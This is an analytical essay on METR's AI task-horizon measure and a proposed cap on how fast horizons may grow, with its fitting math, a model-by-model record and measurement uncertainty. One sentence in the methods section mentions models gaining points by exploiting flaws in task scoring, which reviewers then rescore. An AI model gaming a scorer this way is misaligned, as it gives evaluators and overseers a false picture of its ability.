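# Limiting AI capability growth by the length of tasks models can complete

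## What a task horizon is and how a limit on its growth would work

A task horizon measures an AI model's ability in human working time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities and risks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied it to 13 models from 2019 onwards and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months.

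Because the measure puts old and new models on the same scale, a government, or developers by agreement, could also use it to limit how fast models improve. They would compare a new model's horizon with an earlier model's and forbid increases above a certain factor. The purpose would be to leave enough time for safety work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers who run short of time at one stage can't make sure that the next stage's models are safe. If the next model is only modestly stronger, what testers learned from the current one is also more likely to apply to it.

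### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts with how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the result. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulation to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

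METR times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do these tasks. They mostly get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR pays them bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four), rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time.

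A model then attempts every task several times. It made about eight attempts per task in the 2025 paper, and the number is six according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running results. The model works through a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model gained points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary.

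The longer a task takes humans, the less often models complete it. Averaged over models, the success rate falls almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, and this relationship accounts for about 83% of the variation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement accompanying the paper, suggests this is because AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step.

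For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

log-odds(success) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, so an even chance has log-odds of zero. α sets the height of the curve, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% horizon, t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, with a logarithm of about 1.386, so t = 2^((α − 1.386)/β). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes the same curve as β(log h − log t), where the parameter h is the 50% horizon.

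The fitting program finds the α and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen crossword puzzles count as much as four unrelated tasks.

An example with invented data shows the whole calculation. Suppose a model attempts 15 tasks at each of six lengths, six times per task, for a total of 90 attempts per length.

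| Human time | Passes out of 90 | Success rate | Odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 72 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 45 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 18 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of the length halves the odds, so β is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. At one hour log₂(t) is zero and the odds are two to one, so α is 0.693 as well. The 50% horizon is 2^(0.693/0.693), which is two hours. The 80% horizon is 2^((0.693 − 1.386)/0.693), which is half an hour. (Real results scatter around the curve, and METR's error bars often reach a factor of two in either direction.)

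Now suppose a successor model has the same β and an α of 1.386. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour, both double the old model's. The new model passes four-hour tasks as often as the old one passed two-hour tasks, and it passes 60 of 90 attempts at two-hour tasks, up from 45. With a curve of this slope, doubling the horizon never raises the success rate at any one task length by more than about 17 percentage points, which is less than "doubling" may suggest.

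### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

Newspapers and readers often misread METR's chart, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes this to the complexity of the measures. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human about two hours, but a common mistake is to think the model works by itself for that long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still counts as one-hour work, because a thousand people could share the problems out. A long task in METR's sense is harder to divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes the next fault.

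It is also a mistake to take a two-hour horizon to mean that the model can do whatever a person can do in two hours. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and horizons in other kinds of work can be far longer or shorter. The two hours are also measured for someone new to the job, like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues took real repairs from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that rate, two hours of a contractor's time corresponds to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's.

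Ordinary work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as a novel situation or a need for real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. After adjusting for task length, they found that each additional feature lowered success by roughly 8%. In METR's update of November 2026, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

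Even within the suite, a user can't tell from a model's horizon which tasks of about that length it will complete reliably and which it will always fail. GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

A researcher who co-wrote the original paper points out in a piece for METR (2026) that some work is worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a model can take over. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more labor to fix. The same caution presumably applies to using a cap on the horizon to limit danger. Each doubling is an equal step on METR's scale,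 but nobody has shown that each one adds the same amount of risk.

### The horizon cap

The horizon ratio is the new model's horizon divided by an earlier model's, with both measured at the same success rate and on the same tasks. A horizon cap is a rule that forbids a ratio above a set number, and a doubling cap sets that number at 2.

No one seems to have proposed exactly this rule. Web and news searches in early December 2026 turned up no proponent, though that doesn't prove there is none. It does have relatives, among them Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which suggests that a company commit to advancing no faster than it judges safe, and the limit that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wants to tie to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit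 on AI*, reports. The wider idea goes by the name of "pacing", and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it means or how to put it into operation. A horizon cap would at least be definite, provided that its text fixed six things:

- The ratio, meaning the largest factor by which the new horizon may exceed the old one.
- The success rate. Suppose the successor in the example above had its four-hour 50% horizon but a steeper curve, with a β of 1.386. Its 80% horizon would then be two hours. It would have doubled at 50% and quadrupled at 80%, so a doubling cap would let it through or stop it depending on which rate the rule named.
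- The task suite, together with the human times. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 it re-estimated 14 models, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that each model's horizon changed somewhat. Dividing a horizon from one suite by a horizon from another mixes up progress with the change of test.
- The reference model, against which the new one counts as a step.
- The minimum interval between one permitted step and the next.
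- The measurer, who needs access to models before their release and has to keep the statistics fixed as well. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and some recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

Of the items on this list, the reference model would probably cause the most argument. If it is the developer's own previous model, a company that has fallen behind may never be allowed to catch up, even when its new model is weaker than what its competitors already sell. If it is the best model from any company, that company may catch up in a single jump. It could go from a horizon of one hour to 16 hours without having built or studied any model in between, and its staff would have had none of the practice the cap is meant to give them.

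A model's horizon can also be measured only after the model has been trained, whereas a regulator can check a limit on computing power before training begins. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an earlier proposal for such a limit, would hold growth in computing power to 58% a year. Under a horizon cap, a developer has to guess the horizon in advance, and a wrong guess can leave it with a finished model that it is not allowed to use. The rule would have to state whether "use" includes work inside the company. If it covers only public release, companies can keep increasing the horizons of models they use internally.

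The cap would at least count improvement from any source, because better results on the tasks raise the horizon however they were achieved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays an objection from Anthropic that limiting only pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful attempts.

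METR estimates that measuring a model's task horizon takes at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't measure every model. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent releases that had no horizon measurement. Measurement is optional now, but under a cap every developer would have to wait for it.

### Why the ratio needs an interval

A cap on the ratio between a new model's horizon and a reference model's does not by itself limit growth over time. Suppose a developer doubles its models' horizon in January, takes the January model as the new reference, and repeats this every month for a year. Each step obeys the doubling cap, but the twelve steps together multiply the horizon by 4,096, which turns two hours into 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time human work.

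With a minimum interval of m months, there is room for 12/m steps in a year, and each multiplies the horizon by at most the permitted ratio R. Growth is then at most

R^(12/m) per year.

A doubling every seven months allows 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year. That is also the pace Kwa and colleagues measured for the years up to early 2025, so a cap with these settings would have left the average speed of that period where it was. Other settings give very different results:

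| Permitted ratio | 1 month | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 130 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 16 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 16.8 million | 256 | 10.8 | 4 |

*Largest growth in the horizon per year, by permitted ratio and minimum interval.*

The formula gives a long-run average, and growth in a single year can exceed it. With a seven-month interval, a developer may take one step in January and another in August, which quadruples the horizon within the calendar year.

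Very different rules can also allow the same yearly growth. Limiting growth to a factor of 1.5 every 4.1 months lets task length grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, and so does a limit of 4 every 14 months. Under the first rule, each new model stays close to one that testers already know, but they have only about four months with it. The second gives them more than a year with each model, followed by a much larger jump. Which rule is safer depends on whether testers lack time or familiarity with the next model.

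The rule's definition of a step leaves a loophole. If small updates don't count as steps, a developer can raise the horizon by 40% every month without coming near a ratio of 2, and after 12 months the horizon has grown 57-fold. To prevent this, the rule has to keep the same reference model for the whole interval, so that every model from those months is held to the same limit. The permitted horizon then rises by a factor of R at the end of each interval and stays constant in between.

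The minimum interval between doublings also has to be long. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to improve the next one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Those waits restrict how a company may use a model and don't limit how much stronger its successor may be. If a doubling cap used 14 days as its minimum interval, it would allow 26 doublings a year, a factor of 67 million, which no developer would ever reach. Ninety days would allow four doublings, a factor of 16.

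## What a doubling limit would have said about past models

Without a minimum interval, a doubling cap would mostly have stopped models from the years when horizons grew slowly. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each more than doubled the previous record, when records came one or two years apart. Horizons have grown much faster since then, but companies also release models more often, and most of the later records were less than double the previous one. The measured doubling time is the obvious starting point for choosing a suitable interval.

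### How fast horizons have grown

The first estimate comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of the paper that introduced the task horizon. They tested 16 models from 2019 to 2025 on the 170 tasks, and took the trend from the 12 that were at the frontier when they came out. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at a constant interval, which they estimated at 207 days, or about seven months.

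To see how uncertain the doubling time was, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of task families, tasks and attempts from their data. In 95% of the repeats, the doubling time fell between 166 and 240 days. It had been 212 days in the data that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses. The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would make all the horizons too long but hardly change the doubling time. At an 80% success rate, horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days.

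Even then there were signs of a speed-up. OpenAI's o3 lay well above the trend line, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues also tried SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to public software projects, and got about 70 days. They suspect this figure is too low because the estimated human times for the easiest repairs seem too short, which understates the weaker models' horizons and overstates the growth. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

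METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January 2026 after enlarging its task suite from TH1 to TH1.1. The doubling time was 196 days over the period since 2019, much as before, but 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The new tasks account for part of the difference, since TH1 gives 165 days for models since 2023. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate to 3.6 months.

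| Models behind the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025, TH1 | 207 days | 2.0 times |
| Since 2019, both suites | 196 days | 2.1 times |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 3.1 times |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 5.3 times |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.85 times |

*Published doubling times, and the growth that each implies over seven months.*

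The choice of period and tasks affects the doubling time far more than uncertainty about how long the tasks take people does. Depending on that choice, a regulator could defend any doubling time from three months to seven. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about task lengths through the whole calculation, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

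METR's review of Anthropic's internal research also points to faster progress. METR concluded in October 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

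### The records one by one

The Wikipedia article *METR* lists the published horizons with their release months, and METR's January announcement has more exact figures for some models. METR never ran the three oldest models on TH1.1, so the first four rows below use TH1 and the rest use TH1.1. GPT-4 appears twice because its horizon differs between the two suites, and each ratio uses horizons from only one suite.

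| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Months since last record | Horizon ratio | Passes a doubling cap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – | – |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 15 | 4.5 | No |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 22 | 4.0 | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 12 | 9.0 | No |
| GPT-4, on TH1.1 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – | – | – |
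| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 14 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 11 minutes | 1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 19 minutes | 3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (Anthropic) | October 2024 | 20 minutes | 1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 2 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | 2 | 1.6 | Yes |
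| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 2 | 2.02 | No |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 3 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | under 1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |

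*Successive record 50% horizons, each compared with the record before it. Two models that came within a minute of GPT-4 are left out.*

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is the largest. Under a doubling cap, OpenAI would have had to build three models in between, with horizons of roughly one, two and five minutes. (Using GPT-4's shorter horizon from the newer suite brings the ratio down to about six, which is still far above the cap.)

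The cap would have stopped GPT-3.5, even though the horizon was growing more slowly than its long-run average. GPT-3.5 had four times GPT-3's horizon but arrived 22 months later, which is one doubling every 11 months. The cap would have allowed every step of a much faster rise between May and December 2024, when the record horizon grew more than sixfold, from 6 minutes to 38.

The o3 model would have exceeded the cap by one minute, with a horizon of 121 minutes against a limit of 120. On the older suite, its horizon was 94 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56, a ratio of 1.7, so it would have passed. METR's error bars for o3 run from 74 to 201 minutes.

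Claude Opus 4.6 may also be misclassified. Its figure of 11 hours 59 minutes includes METR's statistical correction of March 2026, but the figure for GPT-5.2 seems to predate it. With the earlier figure of 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, the ratio is 2.2, which is above the doubling limit.

This suite could not have shown whether the next step after Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the limit. Twice that model's horizon is 24 hours, and METR warned when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

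### What a seven-month interval would have changed

Suppose a regulator had started from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, with a permitted ratio of 2 and a minimum interval of seven months. The limit would have been 7 minutes at first, 14 from October 2023, 28 from May 2024, and 56 from December 2024.

The limit would not have delayed any model in the table released before 2025, because horizons barely grew in the year after GPT-4 and the unused room under the limit added up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, would have come out five months late, in July 2025, and o3 ten months late, in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 would have to wait until April 2027, 14 months after its actual release. The delays would be longer if the limit at each step were twice the horizon of the best model companies had released, because they would then lose any room they hadn't used.

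All this assumes that companies would have trained the same models on the same dates, which they probably wouldn't have. A company that expects to wait a year before using a model has less reason to pay for it now, and it learns less from customers in the meantime.

At the pace of November 2026, the same rule would be much more restrictive. Seven months of ordinary progress would multiply the horizon by about 3.85, but the rule would only allow it to double. A model that developers could build after one year would not be legal until almost two years had passed.

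This may be what a supporter of the cap wants. If testers needed seven months per doubling when horizons were short, it's hard to see why they'd need half as long now. A regulator could instead keep the interval in line with the latest trend, but a doubling every 3.6 months lets horizons grow tenfold a year, and such a cap would slow only a company that was pulling ahead of the trend. The doubling time shows how much delay a given interval would cause, but it seems better to base the interval on how long testers need, which the doubling time doesn't measure.

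### Whose model counts as the last one

The table compares each record with the previous record, whichever company held it. If each model were instead compared with its own developer's best earlier model, the limit would have stopped seven of the 12 record-setting models from GPT-4o onwards, rather than only o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had 1.6 times the horizon of OpenAI's o1 but three times that of Anthropic's previous best. The record has kept passing between companies, so each company's improvements on its own best model are larger than the improvements in the record.

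The harsher method, which compares a model with the developer's own earlier models, would also stop models that are nowhere near the record. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came out in September 2024 with a 50% horizon of about 5 minutes, up from 2 minutes for Qwen2-72B three months earlier. This method would have forbidden it, because its horizon was about 2.5 times as long as its predecessor's. GPT-4 had reached the same horizon 18 months before, and o1-preview, released the same month as Qwen2.5-72B, had a horizon of 22 minutes on the same suite. It's hard to see what danger the ban would have averted. The method also has a problem with a company's first model, which has no predecessor to compare it with.

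If the reference is the best model from any company, Qwen2.5-72B passes easily, but so do very large jumps by a single company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had a horizon of 40 minutes in June 2025, and five months later Gemini 3 Pro had one of nearly four hours. That is about a sixfold increase, though the two measurements come from different suites, and the newer suite gave some recent models longer horizons. A sixfold jump by one company is the kind of step the cap is meant to prevent, but Gemini 3 Pro would have passed because its horizon was only 1.1 times that of GPT-5, then the record holder.

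The two methods could be combined. A developer could be free to match any horizon that another developer's public model had reached at least a year earlier, and the doubling cap relative to its own last model would apply only above that level. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-72B would have been roughly at the limit of what its developer could freely match, and Gemini 3 Pro would have failed. The one-year period is arbitrary, but the combined rule separates a company that is catching up with well-studied models from one that is jumping to the front.

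### Whether the growth is exponential

A doubling time describes the data well only if the growth is exponential. METR compared three kinds of curve for models up to March 2025. A linear curve adds the same number of minutes to the horizon every month, an exponential curve multiplies it by the same factor, and a hyperbolic curve multiplies it by a rising factor until it becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential curve fitted much better than the other two.

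In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR too quickly dismissed a fourth candidate, the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, grows fastest at an inflection point and then levels off at a ceiling. They fitted one to METR's figures for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and found that the inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Their curve's average squared error was about 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

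That comparison favors the sigmoid more than it should. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, so an error of five minutes counts the same for both, even though GPT-2's horizon is only two seconds. As a result, the last few models determine nearly the whole curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimize different errors and aren't directly comparable.

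Ge and colleagues also explain why growth might look exponential and still be about to stop. In their model, the horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, which means training models to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this in September 2024. Because the two sigmoids are multiplied, rapid gains in reasoning can hide the fact that the basic model has stopped improving much. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing until the last one levels off. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Their fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning.

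METR replies that growth hasn't slowed, and that the early half of a sigmoid looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. Later results support METR's reply in the case of the simple sigmoid. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes on TH1, so the ceiling should be around three and a half hours. But in December 2025 METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, at 4 hours 49 minutes on that suite. The version with two sigmoids is harder to rule out, since its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026. METR's work of autumn 2026 suggests faster growth, though, and Ge and colleagues offered their model only as a plausible alternative and said that continued exponential growth was plausible too.

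Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) asks the opposite question, whether growth has been faster than exponential. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight curves to the logarithm of METR's horizons and to three other measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked the curve's predictions against the models of the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the process. This test is stricter than the one Ge and colleagues used because it judges each curve only on data the curve has not yet been fitted to.

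Two separate trends, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the METR horizons and two of the other three measures better than a single exponential did. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration. None of the eight curves it tried was a sigmoid, though two could have captured a slowdown between an earlier and a later trend. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth rate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change in METR's horizons to October 2024 and puts the speed-up at 40%.

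The evidence best fits roughly exponential growth in horizons until 2024 and faster exponential growth since then. Ge and colleagues and Epoch AI both attribute the speedup to the arrival of reasoning models, but they disagree on whether the effect will wear off.

A cap on the horizon ratio can be applied whichever growth curve is right, because it needs only two measured horizons. If horizons grew by a fixed ten hours every seven months, the step from 10 hours to 20 would just meet a doubling cap, while the step from 50 to 60 would be a ratio of only 1.2. The cap would soon stop constraining new models, as it would if growth followed a sigmoid. On a hyperbolic curve, each interval would contain more doublings than the last, so the waits imposed by the cap would grow faster and faster.

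Choosing the number is a separate question, because a cap's drawbacks depend on how much growth it prevents. Kwa and colleagues use a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone, partly because a new employee starts to be useful after about that long. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, which would have to double 3.8 times to reach a month. That would take about 14 months at one doubling every 3.6 months and about 27 months under a cap of one doubling every seven months, so the cap would delay the milestone by roughly a year. If growth levels off before then, the cap will have no benefits or drawbacks.

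## Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6: can one step be measured?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, up from about 5. If the reference model is the developer's own previous model, the horizon ratio is about 2.45, and a doubling cap would have stopped the release. (The ratio of 1.8 in the table of records compares Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which held the record in between.) But the measurement is too imprecise to establish that the horizon doubled. METR's results probably show that Opus 4.6 is stronger than Opus 4.5, but the true ratio could easily be 1.5 or 4.

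### Two figures within two weeks

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, published on February 20, 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

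METR's note on modeling assumptions, by a researcher named Barry, explains the mistake. Instead of maximizing only the probability of the recorded passes and failures, the program maximized

10 · L − β²

where L is the logarithm of that probability. The second term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians call this regularization, and they use it to stop a fit from following random quirks in the data too closely. Here it made every curve a little too flat. Opus 4.6 passes nearly all the short tasks, which hold the left part of its curve in place, so a flatter curve comes down to 50% at a longer task length. For weak models the effect tended to go the other way. METR now multiplies L by 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

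A mistake that lengthens strong models' horizons and shortens weak ones' also inflates the ratio between them. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 17% but Opus 4.5's by only about 8%, from about 5.3 hours to about 4.9, so the ratio fell from 2.7 to 2.45. A cap of 2.5 on that ratio would have blocked Opus 4.6 in February and allowed it in March, although the model and its test results were the same.

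### How METR calculates the intervals

METR calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, the same repeated resampling of task families, tasks and attempts that Kwa and colleagues used to get their range for the doubling time. For each model, the program draws 79 families at random from the suite's 79, putting each one back after drawing it, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks and attempts in the same way, then fits a new curve and records the horizon. The interval is the middle 95% of these horizons.

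Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Running each task more often would help little, because a model's repeated attempts at the same task usually all pass or all fail. This is true of 83% of the sets of attempts, whereas Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that it would be true of about 60% if the attempts were independent.

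The longest tasks matter most for measuring Opus 4.6, and there are few of them. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

Suppose the bootstrap drew 19 tasks directly from these 19. The draws would include an average of five tasks that Opus 4.6 never solves, with between two and nine in about 95% of draws. With nine, the curve falls steeply and the horizon is short, but with only two, the curve has barely fallen where the data end, and the program has to extend it further to find where it reaches 50%. The interval can therefore stretch to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task.

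More long tasks would narrow the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But models improved faster than the suite grew, and METR (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

### The uncertainty of the ratio

An error in either model's horizon also affects the ratio between them. In a note for METR about Opus 4.5's older figure of 4 hours 49 minutes, one of the original paper's main authors says they have no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 3.4 times as long as a 3.5-hour horizon but 1.8 times as long as a 6.5-hour one, so uncertainty about Opus 4.5 alone is enough to change the conclusion.

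| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.6 to 11 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

*Both horizons on TH1.1 after the correction. The interval for Opus 4.5 is the one METR published before the correction, scaled down along with the estimate.*

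Dividing the extremes gives a ratio from 0.5 to 25. That range is too wide, because reaching either end would take two unlikely errors in opposite directions. If the errors in the two horizons were unrelated, their combined size on a logarithmic scale would be the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is too high when METR overestimates Opus 4.6 or underestimates Opus 4.5. Each of those errors is a factor of about 2.3, which has a natural logarithm of about 0.82. The square root of 0.82² + 0.82² is 1.16, which corresponds to a factor of 3.2. In the other direction, factors of 5.5 and 1.9 combine to 6.2. The ratio would then lie between 2.45 ÷ 3.2 and 2.45 × 6.2, or roughly 0.8 to 15.

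From those numbers, a regulator couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.5. But the calculation overstates the noise because it treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests.

### Comparing the models task by task

Both models attempted the same tasks, so much of the error from an unusually easy or hard set of tasks cancels in the ratio of their estimates. METR's published intervals don't account for this cancellation, because METR bootstraps each model separately. They indicate how far each estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. According to METR's note on limitations, the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller".

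A paired comparison, which compares scores task by task, can detect a difference far too small to see in the intervals, as a test that METR ran for another purpose shows. In January 2026 METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and ran five models on the old tasks under both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes under Inspect (39 to 150). These intervals overlap almost completely, but in the paired comparison o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and so did GPT-4o. Pairing would help less with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because two different models have less in common than one model under two programs.

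To get a paired interval for their ratio, METR would draw one set of families and tasks, fit both models' curves to that same set, divide the horizons, and repeat. It doesn't seem to have published such an interval for this pair, although it puts its raw results online. The width would depend on how strongly the errors in the two horizons are correlated. If a and b are the errors on a logarithmic scale and r is their correlation, the combined error is

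√(a² + b² − 2rab).

At r = 0 this is the calculation above. The table shows what happens at higher correlations, which are assumptions for illustration.

| Correlation of the errors | Range for the ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 to 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 to 11 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 to 8.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 to 7.9 |

A correlation of just over 0.4 is enough to rule out that Opus 4.6 is no better than Opus 4.5. Ruling out a ratio below 2 would require a correlation of about 0.97, which seems implausibly high for two different models. The upper end stays high in every row because only Opus 4.6's curve extends past the longest tasks in the suite, and Opus 4.5's results don't help estimate how Opus 4.6 would do on 40-hour tasks.

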